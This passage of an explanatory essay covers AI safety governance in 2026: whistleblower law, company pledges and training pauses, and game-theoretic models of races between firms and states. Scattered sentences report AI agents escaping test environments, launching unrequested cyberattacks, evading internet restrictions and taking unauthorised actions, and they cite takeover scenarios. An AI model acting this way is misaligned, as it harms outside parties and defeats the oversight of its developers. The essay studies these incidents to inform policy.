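Anthropic could replace one researcher, so the resignation mattered mainly for the attention it drew. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies then increased public attention further, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Coxon's influence on those calls is hard to judge, because AI models had broken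 out of test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, and many employees had already signed the July letter.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws can reduce what a person loses by acting alone. In the two-engineer game, an engineer who refuses alone gets 0. If compensation or reinstatement raised that payoff to an average of 6, refusing would be the better choice when *p* was above 2/3 instead of 5/6.

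The United States has no general whistleblower law for employees of private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but protects private-sector employees mostly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts, although New York's is broader. An OpenAI model has escaped from its test environment, and it is unclear whether the law would have protected an engineer who had warned the government beforehand that this might happen.

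California went further with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that the governor signed in September 2025. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a violation of the law itself, such as a large developer misleading the public about its safety measures. Employees responsible for addressing the risk of serious incidents may also report a catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken a law.

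The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bans contracts that would stop these employees from making such reports. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done about the report. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

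Such a rule could matter in disputes like one that Sayidali and colleagues describe. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty itself discourages other employees from speaking up.

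SB 53 has large gaps. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An engineer would struggle to estimate such numbers in advance. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The law does not protect contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators removed them from the bill. The labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, though a lawsuit could cost it more. The maximum fine is 0.002% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which a developer counts as large.

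The law also covers few companies, because it applies only to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two such developers, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had supported the bill but was not one of them. The law protects only reports to the authorities or to certain people within the company, so it would not cover a public post like Coxon's.

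SB 53 would do little for the developers of the hiring tool, since their employer is probably not a frontier developer and biased hiring is not the kind of catastrophic risk the law covers. If they reasonably believe that the bias is illegal, California's general whistleblower law protects them when they report it to a government agency. That law also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. But if the bias is legal, it doesn't protect an engineer who refuses to build the tool.

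Federal proposals would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger breaks no law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced another bill in October to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, which could include the vendor of a hiring tool.

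Congress could also weaken existing rules. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years and might affect SB 53, depending on its final wording (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The technology industry may not oppose every new rule. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, wants the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026).

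## Will a company hold back while its rivals may not?

Most leading AI companies have promised at some point to limit what they build or release. Some of these promises are unconditional, so the company must hold back regardless of what its rivals do. A conditional promise applies only if, or only while, others hold back too. In a joint promise, several companies bind themselves at the same time under the same rules.

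### What the theory predicts

The example of two vendors of hiring tools shows how much the kind of promise matters. If both repair their tools, each earns 3, and if neither does, each earns 1. If only one repairs its tool, it earns 0, while the other earns 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the assurance game.

If one vendor promises unconditionally to repair its tool and its rival believes the promise, the rival will also repair in the assurance game, because its only reason not to was fear that the first vendor wouldn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival will still not repair, so it will get 5 and the honest vendor will get 0.

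A conditional promise protects the vendor from ending up with 0, provided it can see what the rival is doing. But if each vendor waits for the other to start, both can keep their promises by doing nothing. Cheating may also take time to discover. Suppose the figures are monthly profits, and each vendor stops making repairs for good once it catches the other cheating. Over a year, an honest vendor earns 36. One that cheats from the start and is undetected for *k* months earns 5 a month until it is caught and 1 a month afterwards, a total of 12 + 4*k*. This is more than 36 if *k* is above 6, so cheating is more profitable unless the rival discovers it within half a year.

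When companies commit jointly, none has to hold back first, and they can agree on inspections and penalties in advance. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need measures like these to give them a reason to comply, because if they only made promises, each would still gain by breaking them.

### The record of voluntary promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. These included testing their models before release and protecting the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to run a copy of the model. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

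*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all 16 companies on how closely their publicly disclosed behaviour matched their promises. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was about 50%. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Palantir, scored 0% on the security of model weights.

A company that scored 0% may still have guarded its weights well and told nobody, since some details would be useful to a thief. Apple had also joined a year after the first seven companies. The study's more important finding is that, two years later, it was still highly uncertain whether the companies had kept their word. The commitments were often vaguely worded, and the White House had created no mechanism to check what the companies did or to inform the public. A separate set of White House commitments in 2024, against image-based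 sexual abuse, avoided some of these faults.

The promises companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were stricter. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks stating the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise contained no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead. However, each company set its own thresholds, so it could keep its promise by setting them high.

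The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI (2025) issued a progress report a few days before the summit, listing strict access controls, staged break-ins by internal and external testers, and rewards for people who report security flaws. Readers cannot tell from such a list whether the measures are enough. Eighteen months later, after its AI agents had attacked outside systems, OpenAI decided that its research environments needed much stronger isolation from the internet.

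### Exceptions for rivals

Companies have since made their own safety rules depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The update allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* attributes this change to growing competitive pressure. The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, avoids meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than its rivals'.

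This is a conditional commitment that begins with cooperation, so no company has to wait for another to start. It is also more honest than an absolute promise that the company would break under pressure. But it is fragile when there are many competitors. If a company has five rivals, and each has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If every company had the same clause, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry to just above those of the careless company.

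How much risk one more dangerous system adds depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from another. But if each of two systems has an independent 10% chance of escaping its developer's control, the second raises the chance that at least one escapes from 10% to 19%, almost as large an increase as the first caused.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. A February 2026 revision dropped that requirement and separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. TIME reported that Anthropic still intended to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe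 significant.

The change replaced a promise that applied regardless of rivals with one that depends on the company's position in the race. That fits the theory, because a company gives up less by waiting when nobody is about to overtake it. It also means two companies tied in the race could each decide the promise doesn't apply to them.

### The pauses of 2026

These rules were soon tested. In June 2026, Anthropic warned about AI models that improve themselves and called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models). OpenAI then found early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical"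 level of hacking ability in the company's framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. Straight after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

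Anthropic seemed at first to take a different course. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Around the start of September, however, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause followed two incidents, including one in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions.

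Later in September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and that a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he thought researchers could make good use of an extra year or two with current models.

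The plan had three steps. First, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

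Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, backed the call for a joint slowdown. Their support suggests that the heads of rival companies see some danger in going too fast. But they gave up little by backing it, since doing so does not commit anyone to slowing down first.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time because an agent in a training run had got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

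On 30 November, both companies made new announcements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws for frontier developers and described what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. It had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company had also paused some model launches.

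OpenAI's announcement was mainly a proposal to its rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Elsewhere, OpenAI has offered to start work on voluntary standards with other companies, "with or without government support", including standards for when development should slow or stop.

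| Company | What it did alone | What it asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training in August and September and put its largest planned run on hold | Shared limits on capability and common rules for slowing or stopping |
| Anthropic | Paused some training in the summer, delayed its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait | A wait of 60 to 90 days, outside evaluators at every frontier developer and coordination between governments |

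The two companies' earlier pauses followed failures in their own systems. A company whose agents are attacking strangers has good reason to stop them even if no rival does the same. These pauses show that companies can stop for weeks while competing, but they are weak evidence that a company will make a sacrifice mainly for the sake of others. Anthropic's November delay is a better test because, according to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident prompted it.

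The waiting period most clearly shows the difference between acting alone and acting together. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and asked for 60 to 90 days for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the company will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same. We would expect a company to behave this way in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in an assurance game if it doubted that its rivals would wait too. This behavior matches the complaint in *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' statement, that competition discourages any one company from slowing down.

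### How much time do the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how long each measure would delay more dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median estimates, some with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
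|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods, with help from existing models, while the training run waits. The later run then benefits from that work.

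A waiting period has more effect because it applies again with every new generation of models. Häggström's simple upper estimate for a 14-day wait is a total delay of 84 days, assuming that six more generations lie between today's models and ones that nobody can stop, and that no progress takes place during each wait. But progress does continue, because researchers can still use the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) account for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

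Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but even 126 days is only about a third of a year. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If only one company waited, its rivals could reach the same capabilities first. A company might also avoid some of the wait by calling a new model a minor update.

A delay can have benefits other than time. Anthropic says it needs the six weeks mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment. If better security prevented the theft of a dangerous model, the benefit could be far greater than that of two or three days, because the thief would not be bound by Anthropic's promises. Outsiders can judge whether the delay improved security or alignment only if they learn what the company changed during the six weeks.

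### Is the delay a credible signal?

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. If other companies see Anthropic accept such a loss, they may be more confident that it would keep a joint agreement. In the assurance game, that confidence could be enough for them to cooperate.

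Economists call an action a costly signal if it conveys information because insincere people, for whom it costs more than for sincere people, would find it too expensive. Suppose a careful vendor has the payoffs of the assurance game, while a reckless one has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Persuading the rival to repair its tool raises the careful vendor's profit from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. The reckless vendor could then exploit the rival and earn 5, a gain of 4. If a delay costs both vendors the same, the reckless one would pay for it whenever the careful one would, so the rival learns nothing from it.

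A reckless company may well lose more from a delay than a careful one, because it places no value on the safety work it can do in the meantime and may have planned to use those weeks to get ahead. Giving outside evaluators access is a more convincing signal than a delay, because a company with something to hide has the most to lose from it. The evaluators could also check whether a delay was real.

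Readers of the forum LessWrong raised this doubt in comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would now spend its computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. No public evidence shows that the delay was a trick, but Lifland's estimate is some reason to take the question seriously, because if the delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress, it may not be much of a sacrifice. However, the six weeks and the two or three days measure different things, because a company can lose customers while it waits to release a product even if its research barely slows.

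Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A week earlier, they had briefly fallen below the $83 at which the company first sold them, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. If the delay caused the rise, it cost shareholders nothing and is poor evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices. But one day's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else, or to Amodei's proposal of laws that would also slow Anthropic's competitors.

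The share sale could have made Anthropic either less or more willing to delay. Before a sale, a company has a reason to avoid anything that makes its growth look uncertain. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for one, yet both paused some training that summer. Anthropic announced its longer delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion and could more easily afford to wait. Amodei wrote only that the company had decided on the delay "recently", so it is unclear from the timing whether the sale influenced the decision.

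Some critics suspect that a slowdown suits the company in front, since the leader keeps its lead if everyone slows down equally. ABC News reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so it may have had time to spare. One of President Trump's advisers has called Amodei's proposed laws regulatory capture, meaning that a company is shaping the rules for its own benefit.

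The details of the waiting period count against this suspicion. Anthropic's wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so a follower with a similar rule could immediately use a model that only matched the leader's. Such a rule would slow the leader most and help others catch up. The six-week delay also came with no assurance that anyone else would wait.

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies may copy the leader's careful practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This works better for the leading company, so it is another argument for being in front, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

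Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade-off, since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes fails to do it.

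### Would it be better to stop alone?

Häggström and other writers want companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). They hope a leading company's decision to stop would alarm the public and pressure its rivals. Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

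Roger Dearnaley, another of the commenters on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's position with a rough calculation. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone then makes things worse. The calculation leaves out the possibility that others would follow. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would rise to 95% if everyone slowed down, and let *q* be the probability that Anthropic's stopping would bring this about. Stopping is better if

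0.95*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8

This is true when *q* is above about 57%. But the answer depends heavily on Anthropic being the safer developer. If a rival also had an 80% chance of success, any chance of persuading the others would be enough to justify stopping. Each company may believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, none will stop.

Anthropic could also wait longer than 14 days without halting. It could adopt a 30-day wait and offer to extend it to 60 if OpenAI and Google did the same. It would risk less than if it stopped, and its rivals would know what they could gain by joining. If they refused, it could return to 14 days after a fixed period. This offer would reveal more about the companies' intentions than another statement in favour of a general slowdown.

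Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland believes many years of slower development are needed to make the risk very small. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even if all the American companies kept a joint commitment, they could slow down by no more than about a year before Chinese developers caught up.

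## Why do governments find it hard to agree on limits?

For a slowdown to continue after Chinese developers caught up, other governments would have to take part. A government can solve a dilemma among its own companies by law. If it fines every vendor that sells a biased hiring tool, no vendor loses out at home by repairing its own. But it can't fine companies that operate only abroad, and if it expects other governments to let those companies race, it faces much the same dilemma as the vendors did before the fine. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

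In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman gives three reasons why governments have talked about limits more than they have set them. First, power has moved to private companies. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. Second, most states worry more about regulating too much than too little, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. Third, global institutions handle collective action problems badly, and most have no seat for the companies that dominate AI.

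The first reason is partly a matter of political will. Chesterman notes that China broke up its technology companies between 2020 and 2023, even though this wiped trillions of dollars off their value. The second reason, fear of losing industry, matters more here because it gives a government a motive to wait for others to regulate first.

### Do companies leave?

The fear that companies will relocate has influenced policy more than the evidence seems to justify. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, so a company can't escape it by moving its headquarters.

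These cases provide little evidence about stricter rules, since SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A limit on what companies may develop would also be easier to escape than a rule on what they may sell. A company could train a forbidden model abroad and still sell it at home, unless the government also banned the finished product.

Companies can move their computing abroad more easily than they can relocate. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent such chips in data centres elsewhere. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted in November 2026 to restrict these rentals too. Relocation is therefore a problem for some rules, but a government that controls a scarce input can sometimes extend its rules to the new location.

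The United States has removed some of its own AI rules in order to compete. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information, and that the White House then published a plan titled "Winning the Race".

### Is AI like the climate?

Juvshik compares AI to climate change, where each country gains from others' emission cuts even if it makes none itself. The Paris Agreement is voluntary, and the United Nations cannot enforce it. If the EU and China cut their emissions, the United States and India could benefit while continuing to emit. Juvshik argues that China and Japan could likewise continue their AI programmes if the United States regulated its own.

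The comparison with climate change is useful, but some differences make limits on AI easier to agree on and others make them harder. One difference that helps is that almost two hundred countries emit greenhouse gases, while only a few have frontier AI developers, and the largest of these would bear much of the damage from an AI disaster. The larger a country's share of the damage, the more reason it has to pay for safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs a country $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of damage worldwide. A country that would suffer 2% of that damage saves only $200 million, so it won't pay. A country that would suffer 20% saves $2 billion and would pay even if no other country did.

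However, a country that holds back on AI may also give up a lead. If that lead is worth 5 to it, the country gives up 6 in total by adopting the safeguard, which is no longer worthwhile. AI is also a military technology, so a country that stops developing it might become easier to attack, which isn't a risk when it closes a coal plant. Negotiators therefore often look to nuclear arms control instead. But Chesterman points out that nuclear weapons require particular materials and are hard to hide, while "AI" covers a vast range of software. Governments also created the International Atomic Energy Agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt, and AI has had no comparable disaster.

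### A race between two states

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, models such a race between two states, with much the same rules as Armstrong and colleagues' race between teams. Each state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and an unsafe winner may cause a disaster for both states.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. A state whose performance is ahead by *g* wins with probability

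1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*·*g*))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, and *e* is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. If *m* is 0, the result is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and a 99% chance when *m* is 50.

Suppose the states are equally capable, know this, and regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. If one state cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times that amount. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but this matters to the state only if it wins, which happens half the time. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 2/*m*, so the chance of disaster is 50% when *m* is 4 and 80% when *m* is 10.

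If *m* is still 10 but both states know that one is ahead in capability by 1, the lead allows that state to choose a safety level of about 0.90. The other state chooses about 0.11, but it rarely wins, so the overall chance of disaster falls to about 18%.

Information about a rival can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: neither state knows any capabilities, each knows only its own, or both know everything. The race is always at least as safe when neither knows anything as when each knows only its own capability. Letting both know everything can be safer or more dangerous than letting each know only its own, depending mainly on decisiveness (*m*). In their main example, it is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is higher. They also consider the extreme case where the better performer always wins, with total hostility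 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 3. The chance of disaster is then about 15% if each state knows only its own capability and about 30% if both know everything.

The paper illustrates this with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States knew that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, yet by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented some of this build-up. But the case doesn't fit the model well. The Americans held a false belief rather than none, and much of the race was for more missiles rather than for a new technology, a distinction the paper draws.

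The model implies that states should share information about their AI capabilities while progress is uncertain, and be more careful about sharing it when a small lead could decide the outcome. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are following different paths and that there is no single finish line. If he is right, a small lead is not very decisive, and openness should help. But if AI that improves itself could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, openness may do harm.

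In the basic model, the losing state's safety shortcuts do no harm. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both states' safety levels affect the outcome, each state takes less care because it gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version fits AI better, since a laboratory in second place can also lose control of a model.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

In that model, states never get the option of stopping together. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether states would take that option. They start by assuming, as people who favour racing usually do, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The developer might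 lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Whoever controlled the system could overthrow the government at home.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. Their example gives a state these payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival will hold back, the state's expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even weak evidence that the rival will hold back would be enough to justify it.

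The argument depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The first two dangers are good reasons to think the number is low. The third is a weaker reason, because it threatens citizens more than the officials who decide, and some of those officials might welcome the extra power.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that fears for its survival could still race to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States will then build it, because 10% is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it could get the chance of China building superintelligence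 below 10%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that because a catastrophe would hit both sides no matter who caused it, the harm cancels out when a state compares racing with waiting, and only the fear of being beaten remains. This is correct if the rival is certain to go ahead and a second project adds no risk, but not if waiting could lead the rival to wait too, because the catastrophe might then be avoided. Much of the dispute is therefore about what each government expects the other to do.

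In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to cover both possibilities in one model. Two states choose between a pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, both may pause, both may race, or each may pause only if it trusts the other to pause. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

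In a simplified calculation, a government's choice to race or pause depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Let a safe victory be worth 1, a mutual pause 0.5 and a catastrophic loss of control −*C*. If a state that races while the other pauses has a 15% chance of catastrophe, it gets 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average, which is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 2.3. So a government that gives catastrophe slightly more weight than victory will race even if its rival pauses, while one that gives it three times as much weight will pause if its rival does.

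Roussel and colleagues say there seems to be little room for a pause now, but they expect there to be more as people become more worried. Their evidence is mostly open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Governments do not always share these fears or act on them. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

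### Does talk of a race create one?

In an assurance game, a state that wrongly believes its rival is racing will race as well. In the 1950s, belief in a "missile gap" led the United States to race against an opponent that was behind. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of an arms race was itself dangerous, because it could lead states to see each other as threats, avoid dialogue and cut corners. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a thesis from the University of Chicago, argues that the same language now shapes budgets, military planning and industrial policy.

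It is hard to tell how much of the competition comes from the language. Some of it would exist anyway, because companies in both countries want to sell the best models. In 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, took this as proof that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone.

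That is a strong argument against stopping alone, at least for long, but not against a mutual limit, which would bind Alibaba too. Some writers therefore propose that the United States race first and negotiate afterwards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses this plan, under which Washington would use a commanding lead to set up an international safety regime. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes a similar argument in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, where he doubts that there would be talks with China if China were ahead.

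A lead gives the United States something to bargain with. But the plan assumes that the leader will still want limits once it is winning, and that the country that is behind won't take desperate risks in the meantime. In September 2026, Trump gave some reason to doubt the first assumption when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### What the United States and China have agreed

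Talks have begun nonetheless. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They met again in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then issued its own written statement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November.

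Before the next meeting, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

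Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This was a spoken account. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. It is unclear, for example, whether a person who approves a list of targets in seconds counts as "involved", or how either country could check that the other was complying.

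So far the two governments have mainly agreed on things that require them to give up little. Both gain if a warning about a runaway AI model arrives in time, although the sender has to admit a failure. Neither has publicly accepted a limit on how capable its models may become or how fast it may develop them.

Competition over chips has intensified. The Commerce Department moved against the use of overseas data centres in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne reported. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. Bessent saw no conflict between the talks and the competition, and told CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

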